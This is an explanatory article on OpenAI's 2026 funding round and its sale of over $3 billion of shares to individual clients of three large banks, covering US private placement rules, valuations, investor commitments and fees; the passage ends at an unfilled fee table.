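# OpenAI's 2026 share sale to individual investors through JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs

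## What is a private placement, and who may buy in one?

A private placement is a sale of shares or other securities to selected investors, without the registration and prospectus that a public offering needs. Start-ups, hedge funds and large established companies all raise money this way. OpenAI did so in early 2026, when it sold more than $3 billion of shares to individual clients of JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs. Most buyers are institutions and wealthy people, because a company's exemption from registration under US law depends largely on who the buyers are.

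### Funding rounds and valuations

A private company usually raises capital in a funding round, in which it creates new shares and sells them to a group of investors at an agreed price. The two sides first agree on the pre-money valuation, which is what the business is worth before the new money arrives. Dividing this by the number of existing shares gives the share price. The post-money valuation is the pre-money valuation plus the new money.

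For example, an invented company has 8 million shares. The company and its investors agree on a pre-money valuation of $80 million, or $10 a share. The investors pay $20 million for 2 million new shares, so the post-money valuation is $100 million and they own 20% of the company. A founder's 4 million shares are still worth $40 million, but her stake has shrunk from 50% to 40%.

Suppose the same company raises another $30 million a year later, at a pre-money valuation of $150 million. It has 10 million shares before the sale, so the price is $15 a share and the post-money valuation is $180 million. The post-money valuation has risen 80% since the first round, but the first investors' shares have gained only 50%, because $30 million of the increase is cash from the new investors. Comparing the old post-money valuation with the new pre-money valuation gives an earlier buyer's gain, but overstates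 it if the company has issued other shares in between, for example to its staff. Neither valuation is a market price set by trading on a stock exchange. In the first round, investors paid $20 million, and the parties applied the price they had negotiated to 8 million shares that nobody had sold.

### Why some sales need no registration

US companies may not offer or sell securities unless they have registered the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or an exemption applies, as SEC staff explain in *Private Placements under Regulation D*, a bulletin for individual investors. The exemption behind most private placements is Section 4(a)(2) of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers sales "not involving any public offering". Under this exemption, buyers must know enough about finance to judge the investment or be able to bear its risk, have access to the sort of information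 a prospectus would contain, and agree not to resell to the public, according to the SEC's *Private Placements* (2024).

No rule fixes the exact limits of Section 4(a)(2). The more buyers there are, and the more distant their relationship with the company's managers, the harder it is to show that the exemption applies, and an offer to a single unsuitable person can put the whole offering in breach. A company selling to hundreds of strangers would probably prefer to use Regulation D, a set of SEC rules that offers more certainty. Rule 506 of the regulation provides two ways to sell shares, neither of which limits the amount raised.

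Under Rule 506(b), the company may not advertise the offering. It may sell to any number of accredited investors (people who pass a test of income, wealth or professional qualification) and to at most 35 others, who must understand what they are buying, alone or with an adviser's help. The company must supply disclosure documents and financial statements if it includes any of these others, but it can decide what to disclose if it sells only to accredited investors.

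A company that cannot advertise must find buyers among people it or its broker already knows. SEC staff look for a "pre-existing, substantive relationship" with each person who receives an offer, and they gave further guidance on this in January 2026. Free Writings & Perspectives' *More CDI Updates from the SEC Including More Clarity on Integration Rules* (2026) summarises the guidance as follows. Whether such a relationship exists depends on the facts, particularly the quality of the relationship, and a company will probably find it harder to show one if it has not done business with the person before, especially in an offering over the internet. A private bank that has dealt with its clients for years and keeps a file on each one's finances is well placed to meet this standard.

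Publicity can still put a private sale at risk. In January 2011 Goldman Sachs invited some of its richest clients to buy into Facebook, then a private company, at a valuation of $50 billion. After the news got out, Goldman dropped its American clients from the deal. According to CNNMoney's *Sorry, Americans* (2011), the bank said that so much press coverage might not fit the legal requirements for a private sale in the United States, and that nobody had required or requested its decision. Facebook (2011) announced that a Goldman fund for non-US clients had still invested $1 billion and that investors had wanted more than was on offer.

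Goldman could not yet use Rule 506(c), which followed from the JOBS Act of 2012 and lets a company advertise as widely as it likes. But every buyer must then be an accredited investor, and the company must take reasonable steps to verify this, according to the SEC's *General solicitation* (2024). Under Rule 506(b), the company needs only a reasonable belief that the buyer qualifies.

Verification used to mean collecting tax returns, bank statements or letters from accountants, which many companies disliked. SEC staff made it much easier in March 2025. Under the new method, as the law firm Dechert describes it, an individual agrees to invest at least $200,000 and states in writing that they are accredited and that no third party is financing the purchase. The company may accept this unless it actually knows the statement to be false. The two routes therefore differ less in practice for sellers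 that require large minimum investments.

On either route, the company must file a short notice, Form D, with the SEC within 15 days of the first sale. The form briefly describes the company, its managers and the offering. Filing it does not mean the SEC has approved the offering.

### Who counts as an accredited investor

An individual can qualify in three main ways, which the SEC's *Accredited Investors* sets out:

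- an income above $200,000 in each of the past two years, or $300,000 together with a spouse or live-in partner, and a reasonable expectation of the same this year;
- a net worth above $1 million, alone or with a spouse or partner, leaving out the main home;
- a Series 7, 65 or 82 licence in good standing, which are qualifications for people who sell securities or advise on them.

Retirement accounts count towards net worth, and some debts on the home reduce it. In the SEC's example, three people each own $1.22 million of countable assets and owe $200,000 in ordinary debts. Jane Doe qualifies, with a net worth of $1.02 million. John Smith does not, because $100,000 of a recent loan against his house also counts as a debt. James Lee does not qualify either, because his mortgage exceeds the value of his house by $100,000.

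SEC staff justify the test by saying that such buyers are financially sophisticated and can "fend for themselves or sustain the risk of loss". But wealth is better evidence that someone can bear a loss than that they understand an investment. Someone who inherits $2 million passes immediately, however little they know about shares, while an accountant who earns $150,000 and has modest savings does not.

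The test has also become much easier to pass. Around 18.5% of US households qualified in 2022, against 1.8% in 1983, according to the SEC's *Exploring Accredited Investors* (2025). This is mostly because prices and incomes have risen while the SEC has not adjusted the income and wealth thresholds for inflation since the early 1980s.

Changes are under discussion, but none had altered the individual thresholds by early December 2026. On 30 September the SEC (2026) asked for public comment on letting people qualify by passing an exam, which the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's own regulator, would develop. It also asked whether to admit chartered financial analysts, certified public accountants, certified financial planners and holders of some additional FINRA licences. According to *SEC Takes Two-Track Approach to Private Assets* (Hunter, 2026), the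 exam would have about 75 multiple-choice questions and cost around $100, and any adult who passed would be accredited for ten years. The exam would test people's knowledge but not whether they can afford to lose the money.

Comments were open for 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, so the comment period could not have closed before the end of November. On 30 November, Alois (2026), in *Robinhood CEO Advocates On Behalf Of Accredited Investor Expansion, Exam*, still described the rule change as forthcoming. The House has also passed the INVEST Act of 2025, which would update the definition, but American Action Forum's *The Accredited Investor Definition* calls the bill's future uncertain because the Senate Banking Committee reportedly plans separate legislation.

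### The holder-of-record limit

A company can raise any amount of money privately, but Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 limits how many shareholders it can have and stay private. According to an SEC release on the JOBS Act, a company must register its shares if, on the last day of its financial year, it has more than $10 million in assets and a class of shares with either 2,000 holders of record or 500 who are not accredited investors. It then has 120 days to register. Once registered, it must publish regular reports, much as a listed company does, even if it has never sold shares to the public.

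A holder of record is whoever the company's register lists as the owner. Under Rule 12g5-1 (eCFR, *Definition of securities “held of record”*, as of August 2026), a corporation, partnership or trust counts as one holder, however many people have a stake in it. Shares that employees received as pay do not count. A company with 1,500 holders of record might want to sell to 3,000 clients of a bank. If they all buy directly, it has 4,500 holders and must register. If the bank pools them in three partnerships of 1,000 clients each, the company has 1,503 holders. The partnerships also issue securities, but with 1,000 holders each, they too stay under the 2,000-holder threshold.

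As a safeguard against this, the people behind the vehicle count as holders if the company knows, or has reason to know, that the form of holding serves "primarily to circumvent" the limit. The limit was 500 holders when Goldman planned its Facebook vehicle. MPR News' *Report says Facebook nets $500 million investment* (2011) relayed the view that the vehicle might count as one investor even with thousands of clients in it. Fortune's *New Facebook Goldman Info Including Why Facebook Is Doing the Deal* (2011) doubted this, saying the SEC might well count the clients individually. The JOBS Act later raised the limit to 2,000 and told the SEC to examine whether it needed new tools to enforce the safeguard, according to Holland & Knight's *JOBS Act Section 504 Report* (2012).

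The word "primarily" weakens the rule, because it is hard to prove that evasion was a pooled vehicle's main purpose when the vehicle has other uses. It lets the company deal with one shareholder instead of a thousand, and collect one signature when it needs consent. *Legal Guardrails for a Unicorn Crackdown*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, argues that the 2,000-holder trigger has "no real constraining effect", since one holder of record can easily represent thousands of owners. The article also discusses an SEC plan to count the people behind every vehicle, but the SEC had not made that change to the rule by August 2026.

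### Pooled vehicles and their fees

These arrangements often use a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company or partnership that exists to hold one investment for several investors. A feeder fund also pools investors' money, but passes it to another fund, which makes the investment. The client owns an interest in the SPV or feeder fund. The SPV, or the fund that the feeder invests in, owns the shares, and its manager typically votes them, deals with the company and decides when to sell.

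A vehicle that pools money to buy securities would ordinarily have to register as an investment company, as a mutual fund does. The SEC's *Private Funds Capital Building Blocks* describes the usual ways to avoid this. A fund under Section 3(c)(1) of the Investment Company Act may have no more than 100 beneficial owners. A fund under Section 3(c)(7) has no such cap, but it may admit only qualified purchasers. An individual qualifies by owning at least $5 million in investments, according to the statutory wording reproduced by the property-fund association INREV. For institutions the figure is generally $25 million, according to the Investment Adviser Association's *Key Considerations in Forming Private Funds*. The 1,000-client partnerships in the invented example exceed the 100-owner cap, so they would have to turn away a client with $2 million, even though that client is an accredited investor.

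Three charges are common when people invest through a vehicle. A placement fee is a one-off payment from the buyer or the company to the bank or broker that finds the buyers. A management fee is a yearly percentage of the money invested or committed. Carry is a share of the profit that the manager or bank keeps when the investment pays out.

Fortune reported that Goldman charged clients in its Facebook offering 4% of their initial commitment and 5% of any profit. A client who put in $1 million paid $40,000 at the start. If the stake had doubled, Goldman would have taken about $50,000 more. If it had only held its value, the client would have lost $40,000 to the initial fee. A hypothetical 1% yearly management fee would cost another $50,000 over five years, however the shares performed.

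Charges add up when one investment vehicle buys through another, and investors cannot always see them. In a case over two funds that held Facebook shares, the SEC found that their manager, Albukerk, had bought the stock through an entity his wife controlled, then sold interests in that entity to the funds at a mark-up. He also took a brokerage fee, and investors paid significantly more than the offering documents disclosed. Albukerk settled without admitting or denying the findings.

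Registered advisers can generally charge carry only to "qualified clients", who must meet a separate wealth test. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Raises Threshold for Qualified Client Status Effective June 29 2026* (2026) reports that the test rose on that date from $1.1 million to $1.4 million under the adviser's management, or from $2.2 million to $2.7 million in net worth. Qualified purchasers meet the test automatically. The SEC's September proposals would instead loosen the rule by letting advisers charge performance fees to any accredited investor, as Hunter explains.

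### What buyers go without

In a public offering, the company publishes a prospectus with audited accounts and a list of risks, and SEC staff can review it before the sale. Accredited buyers in a private placement have no right to any of this. Many companies provide a private placement memorandum, but according to the SEC bulletin it is optional and regulators typically do not review it. Goldman had not yet distributed one for Facebook when Fortune reported the fees, though clients had already received its sales memo. Fraud law still applies, so whatever the company chooses to tell buyers must not mislead them.

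Most companies that sell shares privately publish no annual or quarterly reports, so an owner may learn little about the company between funding rounds. Someone who invested through an SPV may depend on its manager to pass on whatever the company sends.

Selling the shares is even harder. They are "restricted securities", and under the resale rule they commonly use, investors must hold them for at least a year if the company files no regular reports, or six months if it does. The company's own contracts can forbid a transfer for longer, and the investor has to find a buyer who will accept the same restrictions and lack of information. Goldman's clients who invested in Facebook could not sell before 2013. SEC staff advise anyone who buys restricted securities to be ready to hold them indefinitely.

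## How was the $122 billion round put together, and how much of it came from individuals?

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, closed a $122 billion funding round on 31 March 2026. The chip maker Nvidia, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and Amazon had promised $110 billion of this a month earlier. Clients of JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs bought more than $3 billion of shares, about 2.5% of the round.

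### From the first reports to the close

On 17 December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI was in early talks on the round, which could raise as much as $100 billion at a valuation of about $750 billion. A day later The Wall Street Journal put the possible valuation at $830 billion. Both relied on unnamed sources, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Targets $750 Billion Valuation in Next Funding Round*. Amazon was reportedly discussing an investment of around $10 billion at the time, a fifth of what it eventually promised.

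The Journal's figure of $830 billion may have been a post-money valuation, since it equals the $100 billion OpenAI was then seeking plus the $730 billion pre-money valuation it later settled on. OpenAI's current and former employees had sold shares at a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025. From then until February 2026, the value of a share rose by 46%, or less if OpenAI issued many new shares in between.

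OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) gave the first official figures on 27 February. Amazon would invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. OpenAI expected more financial investors to join. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI raises $110 billion in largest-ever private tech funding round* gave the post-money valuation as $840 billion. It described the round as closed, although the investors had only signed agreements and Amazon's and SoftBank's first payments were not due for another month.

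By the end of March, other investors had added $12 billion. On 31 March OpenAI (2026) announced that the round had closed, with investors promising $122 billion in total at a post-money valuation of $852 billion. Subtracting the $122 billion gives a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, the same as in February, so the later investors presumably paid the same price per share as the round's anchor investors, Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank.

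Under its contract, Amazon agreed to pay just under $35 billion for 50,895,254 shares, or about $687.69 each. If the banks' clients paid the same price, before any fees, their $3 billion bought about 4.4 million shares.

Many reports give 1 April as the closing date, mostly because of time zones. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) is timestamped 5:35 am UTC on 1 April, when it was still the evening of 31 March in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

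### Who promised what, and who has paid

The $122 billion was a total of promises, and most of the anchors' money was not due until later.

| Investor | Promised | When due | Paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 billion | $15 billion on 31 March; $35 billion on certain conditions | Yes, all by 31 July |
| SoftBank | $30 billion | $10 billion each on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October | Yes, all by 1 October |
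| Nvidia | $30 billion | $10 billion at the close, on 1 July and on 1 October | Probably |
| Microsoft and 24 other institutions | $7–9 billion | OpenAI announced no dates | Unknown |
| Individual clients of three banks | Over $3 billion | OpenAI announced no dates | Unknown |

Amazon had the most complicated terms. According to Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the SEC, it had to buy $15 billion of shares on 31 March and could buy the other $35 billion at any time, at the same price per share. It would have to buy whatever was left if OpenAI reached certain milestones, which Amazon blacked out in the public version of the contract, or if OpenAI listed its shares in the United States through an initial public offering (IPO) or a direct listing. The commitment would lapse if Amazon had not invested the full amount by 31 December 2028.

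Amazon could also refuse to pay if OpenAI became insolvent, agreed to sell itself or lacked the necessary regulatory approvals. Amazon blacked out some further conditions. The two companies signed an agreement to develop products together on the same day, and Amazon's $35 billion commitment would end if that agreement ended, according to GeekWire's *How Amazon’s $50B OpenAI deal actually works*.

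Press reports suggested that the secret milestone might be artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as AI that matches human reasoning in all areas. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that the company was "not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". GeekWire took this as a sign that the milestone was something else, but Altman was talking about deals that end when AGI is reached, whereas the milestone in Amazon's contract would have triggered a payment.

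Amazon completed its $50 billion investment before OpenAI had gone public. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reports the figures from Amazon's filing of 31 July: $15 billion in the first quarter, $13.7 billion in the second and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June. Amazon did not explain whether it paid because OpenAI had reached the milestone or because it had decided not to wait. It probably chose to make at least the $13.7 billion purchase, because the milestone would have obliged it to buy all the remaining shares within five business days. But the contract also provided for partial purchases if the law allowed Amazon to buy only some of the shares at first, so this is not certain.

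SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) sets out three instalments of $10 billion, on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October in Japan time, with the later payments due earlier if OpenAI listed sooner. SoftBank would receive preferred shares that convert to common shares when OpenAI lists. SoftBank's results of 10 November confirm that it made all three payments. They brought its total investment in OpenAI to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%, according to *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 每经网.

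SoftBank borrowed the money for each instalment. It drew April's $10 billion from a bridge loan, which is short-term credit meant to be replaced with longer-term funds, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). It used another bridge loan for July's instalment and paid October's from a bond sale. That sale raised $11.1 billion in September, a world record for high-yield corporate bonds, according to Newtalk's *軟銀完成對OpenAI的300億美元投資 累計持股達13%* (2026). High-yield bonds pay more interest because the companies issuing them have weaker credit ratings.

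The evidence for Nvidia's payments is less direct. Axios' *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors* reported that Nvidia, like SoftBank, would pay two further instalments of $10 billion on 1 July and 1 October, which leaves $10 billion for the close. Nvidia reports only one total for its purchases of shares in other companies, which was $42.4 billion in the six months to 26 July, according to its *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026). Osmonbekov's *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (2026) reported that the total had reached $58.1 billion by 25 October, so Nvidia spent $15.7 billion in the quarter that included the October instalment. Both amounts are large enough to cover the OpenAI payments, so Nvidia has probably paid on time. But it invests in many AI companies, and the totals do not show how much went to each.

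The investors who joined after February were mostly fund managers. OpenAI named five of them as leaders of the round alongside SoftBank: the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, D. E. Shaw Ventures, MGX, TPG, and accounts advised by T. Rowe Price. Microsoft, a longtime backer of OpenAI, also took part but did not disclose how much it invested. OpenAI listed 19 others, including the asset managers Fidelity, Blackstone and BlackRock (through affiliated funds), the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital, Thrive Capital and Sound Ventures, Singapore's state investment company Temasek, and UC Investments, which manages the University of California's money. The rest were Altimeter, Appaloosa, ARK Invest, Coatue, D1 Capital Partners, Dragoneer, Goanna Capital, Insight Partners, The Paragon Group, Sands Capital and Winslow Capital.

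How much these institutions invested is unclear. Axios divided the round into $110 billion from the anchors, around $3 billion from individuals and the "remaining $7 billion" from institutions. That makes $120 billion, $2 billion less than OpenAI's total. Rounding cannot explain the whole gap, because even $3.5 billion from individuals and $7.5 billion from institutions would add up to only $121 billion with the anchors' $110 billion. Neither Axios nor OpenAI's announcement explains the difference. If OpenAI's total is right and the anchors invested no more than they had announced, the institutions put in nearly $9 billion.

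On either figure, the 25 institutions invested an average of less than $400 million each. At most two of them can have matched the $3 billion that came from the banks' clients, so the individuals as a group were one of the larger investors in the round after the anchors.

### The individuals' share

How important individual investors look depends on what their contribution is compared with. OpenAI said they invested "over $3 billion". The calculations below use $3 billion, so they slightly understate the individuals' share.

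Individuals supplied about 2.5% of the promised money ($3 billion of $122 billion), which is the fairest measure of their part in the whole round. The Next Web's *OpenAI closes record $122 billion round at $852 billion valuation* (2026) used the same measure when it described their contribution as symbolically significant but small. Without them, OpenAI would still have raised $119 billion, even if nobody had taken their place.

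The banks' clients supplied $3 billion, a quarter of the $12 billion that OpenAI added after February. The anchors had already agreed their terms by then, so this share shows how much the clients helped to fill the rest of the round. It would overstate how much OpenAI depended on them, because it leaves out 90% of the money raised.

The individual investors' shares come to about 0.35% of the company at the post-money valuation ($3 billion ÷ $852 billion). SoftBank's stake of about 13% is some 37 times as large. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, owned about a quarter of the company before the new money arrived, judging by OpenAI's figure of more than $180 billion for the foundation's stake at the $730 billion valuation.

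The 0.35% figure includes all the shares investors had promised to buy, even those not yet paid for. If $47 billion had arrived at the close, the company would have been worth $777 billion at the round's price, and the individuals would have owned about 0.39% of it. Their percentage then fell as the anchors paid their later instalments, but the value of their shares at the round's price did not change.

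Individuals supplied a larger share of the cash due at the close, about 6% ($3 billion of $47 billion). The $47 billion consists of $15 billion from Amazon, $10 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, and $12 billion from everyone who joined later. Amazon's and SoftBank's amounts come from their own documents, and Nvidia's is inferred from Axios's account of its later instalments. The weakest assumption is that all the later investors paid in full at the close. If the institutions had paid only half of a $9 billion commitment at first, the total would have been $42.5 billion and the individuals' share about 7%. If the individuals had paid in stages, their share would have been smaller.

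The individuals' $3 billion was more useful to OpenAI in March than its 2.5% share of the round suggests, because most of the anchor investors' money had not yet arrived. Amazon had paid in full by the end of July and SoftBank by 1 October. If Nvidia also paid on schedule, the individuals' share of the cash received had fallen to about 2.5% by then.

### What the money was for

OpenAI described the purpose of the round in broad terms and did not publish a budget. In February it said it needed "compute, distribution, and capital" to meet demand. Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. In March OpenAI called access to compute its strategic advantage, saying that more compute would lead to better models and products, which would bring in revenue to pay for still more compute. It also planned to combine ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its web browsing into a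 single "superapp".

OpenAI was taking in $2 billion of revenue a month but was not yet profitable, as The Next Web noted, and it had promised to spend far more than it was raising. GeekWire lists a $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, which the February deal expanded by $100 billion over eight years. In October 2025 OpenAI had also agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of services from Microsoft's cloud, Azure. These contracts total $388 billion, more than three times the March round. OpenAI has years to pay, so the sums are not directly comparable, but it would need much more than this round to pay for them.

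### Investors who are also suppliers

Some of the money was likely to return to the companies that invested it. In the February deal, OpenAI agreed to use 2 gigawatts of computing capacity running on Amazon's Trainium AI chips. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear power plant. OpenAI also announced that it would use 5 gigawatts of capacity on Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, 3 for running models and 2 for training them. SoftBank is a partner in some of OpenAI's data centres, and Microsoft, which joined the round later, is one of its main cloud suppliers.

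As a simplified example, suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in OpenAI, which spends it all on Nvidia systems it would not otherwise have bought. Nvidia's gross profit was about 75% of its sales in the quarter to 26 July 2026. At that margin, it would earn $7.5 billion on the order before overheads and tax, so its $10 billion of OpenAI shares would in effect have cost it $2.5 billion. A bank client who buys $1 million of the same shares pays the full $1 million and makes money only if their price rises.

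The real saving is smaller, and nobody outside the companies can calculate it. OpenAI uses many Nvidia chips through cloud companies, which take a share of the money. OpenAI would also have bought many chips without the investment, because its training systems already ran on them, so the profit on those sales does not lower the cost of Nvidia's shares in OpenAI.

Critics call such arrangements circular financing, because a supplier pays for some of the demand for its own products. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that a cynic could accuse Nvidia of "generating their own demand", though he thought it had enough cash for the investments. Kisner's main concern was that Nvidia is "double exposed", because a fall in AI spending would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its stakes in AI companies at the same time.

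Besides buying shares in OpenAI, Nvidia agreed in August 2026 to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for an Ohio data centre site that OpenAI will use. In exchange, the site will host only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. Nvidia must pay only if OpenAI's affiliate defaults in certain ways, and the guarantees end if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating.

For individual buyers, the round's structure matters mainly because of how the price was set. OpenAI agreed the $730 billion valuation with three anchor investors, two of which also expected to sell it chips or computing. A supplier can accept a higher share price than a financial investor would, because it also profits from its sales. Firms such as Fidelity, T. Rowe Price and Temasek, which had no chips to sell to OpenAI, later bought at what appears to be the same valuation, which is some evidence that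 the price did not simply reflect the suppliers' interest in sales. But they and the other institutions invested less than a tenth as much as the anchors, so their purchases do not show that OpenAI could have raised $122 billion at that price from financial investors alone.

Amazon's right to buy $35 billion of shares at a fixed price at any time before the end of 2028 gave it another advantage, unrelated to selling chips, because it worked much like an option. Amazon could buy at the old price if OpenAI's value rose, or wait if it fell, and would have to pay only if OpenAI reached the milestone or went public. It gave up this flexibility when it bought the last of the shares in the summer. Bank clients who paid in full in March carried the risk of a fall in value from the first day.

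The individuals' money came without a supply contract, which was an advantage for OpenAI. Amazon could cancel its $35 billion commitment if the companies' product agreement ended, and Nvidia gave its guarantee in return for near-exclusive use of a site. Bank clients had no chips or cloud services to sell, so OpenAI could spend their $3 billion with any supplier it chose.

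## How were the shares sold to individuals through the banks?

OpenAI sold the shares in a private placement to wealthy clients of JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs. It has confirmed the amount and that it sold through banks, but neither OpenAI nor the banks have published the terms. The other details here come from press reports, mostly with unnamed sources, and from how the banks handle other private sales. The most useful comparison is with Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, whose shares Morgan Stanley and Goldman offered to clients in February 2026.

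OpenAI wrote on 31 March that it had reached individuals "through bank channels", but it listed the three banks only as lenders. Their names as sellers of the shares come from interviews with Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer. She told Axios that the buyers were clients of three "very large banks", and named the banks on CNBC a week later. Babu's Reuters report on the CNBC interview, *OpenAI will reserve portion of IPO shares for retail investors*, put "such as" before the three names. That wording would leave room for other banks, but the list fits Friar's earlier count of three.

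### From the price to the clients' accounts

OpenAI aimed to sell $1 billion of shares, according to Friar. It had already agreed a price of about $687.69 a share with the anchor investors by 27 February, and the banks' clients presumably paid the same. A broker's listing from April, Gracia Group's *OpenAI*, gives the same figure for the company's last round, but this is only weak confirmation because the broker could have copied it from Amazon's public filing.

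The banks then offered the shares to clients. The evidence for this is a Bloomberg article of 1 April, *OpenAI Is Falling Out of Favor With Secondary Buyers* (Parmar, 2026), which cited one unnamed person as saying that banks including Morgan Stanley and Goldman had "begun offering" OpenAI shares to wealth clients. But the March round had closed the day before, with more than $3 billion from individuals already in the total. The source was probably describing the sale that had just ended, but the banks may also have had shares left to place. Friar's interview is the only evidence for JPMorgan's part in the sale.

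Banks present such offers in different ways. Morgan Stanley describes one of its programmes for private deals in a client brochure. To join, clients must have a net worth of at least $50 million and be able to research and judge each deal on their own. Morgan Stanley finds the deals, some of them through its own investment bank, and passes them on as a "referral agent" without giving investment advice. To invest, clients must open an account with its wealth management business.

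OpenAI's shares may not have gone through this programme, which normally handles much smaller sums. Morgan Stanley's listed deals from 2024 and 2025 range from $15 million, for a golf course manager, to about $163 million, for SpaceX. If the three banks sold equal parts of the OpenAI placement, each sold about $1 billion, or six times the SpaceX deal. Morgan Stanley would have needed either many more buyers than usual or much more money from each.

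Nobody has described how the banks screened clients, but US law and normal practice make the outline fairly clear. The bank checks that a client meets the wealth test for the offering, often from records it already holds. The client receives whatever documents the company has agreed to share, then signs a subscription agreement, in which they commit a sum of money, confirm that they are eligible and accept the limits on reselling. When the deal closes, the client's money goes to the company or to a vehicle that buys the shares.

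The next step is allocation, which means deciding how much each client gets. Friar said that the sale brought in three times its target, so OpenAI must have agreed to issue more shares than it had planned. It is not known whether every client got the full amount they asked for. If one bank's clients wanted $2 billion of shares and the bank had $1 billion to sell, it could give everyone half of what they asked for, or fill the orders of its most valuable clients first and leave the others with little. Neither OpenAI nor the banks have said how they allocated shares to clients, or how they divided the $3 billion among the three banks.

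### Shares or a stake in a vehicle?

Clients received either OpenAI shares in their own names or an interest in a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) that owns the shares. The SPV is more likely, but no public document confirms it.

A few weeks before the OpenAI sale, Morgan Stanley and Goldman both used SPVs to offer clients part of Anthropic's $30 billion round, according to Private Banker International's *Wall Street banks offered Anthropic access on sharply different fees*, which relays a Financial Times report. This is the best evidence of how the OpenAI shares were sold, because the two sales were alike in most ways that matter here. In each, a large AI company that expected to go public was selling new shares to very rich clients.

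Morningstar's *Retail Investors Gain Pre-IPO Access to OpenAI via ARK ETFs* quotes Emily Zheng, an analyst at PitchBook, a firm that tracks private companies, as saying that OpenAI was bringing in individuals through banks and funds "rather than directly onto the cap table" (the list of who owns a company's shares). In Zheng's view, this let OpenAI accept many investors without the paperwork that each new shareholder creates. But Zheng was commenting on the bank placement and exchange-traded funds together, and did not claim to have seen the terms of either.

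OpenAI might have wanted a vehicle to avoid exceeding the 2,000-holder limit. If the banks' clients had bought $3 billion of shares directly, investing less than $1.5 million each on average, there would have been more than 2,000 of them. That would have put OpenAI over the limit at the end of its financial year and forced it to publish regular reports, even if it had no other shareholders. Three vehicles, one for each bank, would have added only three shareholders.

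This would have seemed less pressing in March, when the press expected OpenAI to list its shares before the end of 2026. Once listed, it would have had to publish reports anyway. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had pushed back its IPO, so it may still be private when its financial year ends.

A vehicle for this many people would probably admit only qualified purchasers, who have at least $5 million in investments. That requirement would exclude few of the clients these banks target. Private Banker International reports that the average client account in Goldman's wealth business is about $70 million and that Morgan Stanley's typical clients hold $20 million or more.

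The evidence that OpenAI's buyers invested through a pooled vehicle is still only circumstantial. Most of the 2024 and 2025 deals in Morgan Stanley's brochure used one, usually run by an outside fund manager. But clients invested directly in the insurance broker HUB International and in PsiQuantum, which is developing a quantum computer. If OpenAI's buyers were few and invested large amounts, they could also have invested directly.

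### The terms that nobody has published

The public record is thinnest on the points that a buyer would ask about first.

| Term | What is public | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum investment | Nothing | Unknown |
| Who could buy | Only wealthy individuals, according to Friar | Accredited investors at least, and qualified purchasers if a large fund held the shares |
| Countries | Nothing | Unknown |
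| Direct shares or a vehicle | Nothing official | A vehicle, as in the Anthropic sale |
| Class of share | A broker's listing has "preferred" | Preferred, which SoftBank also received |
| Price per share | The $730 billion pre-money valuation | About $687.69, as in Amazon's contract |
| Number of buyers | Nothing | 3,000 if they invested $1 million each on average, 600 if they invested $5 million |

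Wealth Professional's *OpenAI’s mega raise tests how much AI hype money can buy*, a summary of press coverage, is the source for Friar's remark that only wealthy people could buy the shares. It does not give the exact test clients had to pass.

The banks' clients may have received preferred shares, which usually rank ahead of common shares if a company fails or is sold, but the evidence is indirect. *How to invest in OpenAI pre IPO*, by the trading platform Forge Global, calls the March round OpenAI's "Series C", a type of label companies normally use for preferred shares. OpenAI did not use the label in its announcement. The banks' clients could also have bought a different class from the one SoftBank bought, with fewer rights.

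A Form D notice could fill several of these gaps. It lists the minimum investment, the number of investors so far, and any sales commissions and who receives them. A fund that a bank sets up for its clients generally files its own notice. Web searches found no notice for the bank placement from OpenAI or from a fund for the banks' clients. One may still exist, because the SEC's database lists a fund's filing under the fund's name, which need not include "OpenAI". OpenAI may also have relied directly on Section 4(a)(2), which does not require the form.

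### What the clients paid in fees

The fees were unusually low. Parmar's source said the banks charged no carry. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had set up its authorised channels "with zero fees". The banks declined to comment.

These two claims differ because a bank can waive carry and still charge a placement or management fee. Taken literally, OpenAI's statement rules out those fees too, but only OpenAI has made it. Neither claim rules out a payment from OpenAI to the banks. If OpenAI had paid them 1% of the money they raised, for example, it would have had $30 million less to spend, even though the clients paid no fee.

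The fees proposed for the Anthropic sale show what clients might otherwise have paid. People who described the proposals to the Financial Times said Goldman proposed a management fee of 1.25% and carry of 17.5% of profits if returns reached at least 8%, while Morgan Stanley proposed a single placement fee of 1%. Goldman's proposed carry is within the range Parmar gave for the bank's usual carry, roughly 15% to 20%.

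Suppose a client invests $1 million on each set of terms and sells after two years, when the shares have doubled in price. Assume also that Goldman charges its management fee each year on the original investment.

| Terms | Fees if the shares double | Fees if the price does not change |
|---|---|---|
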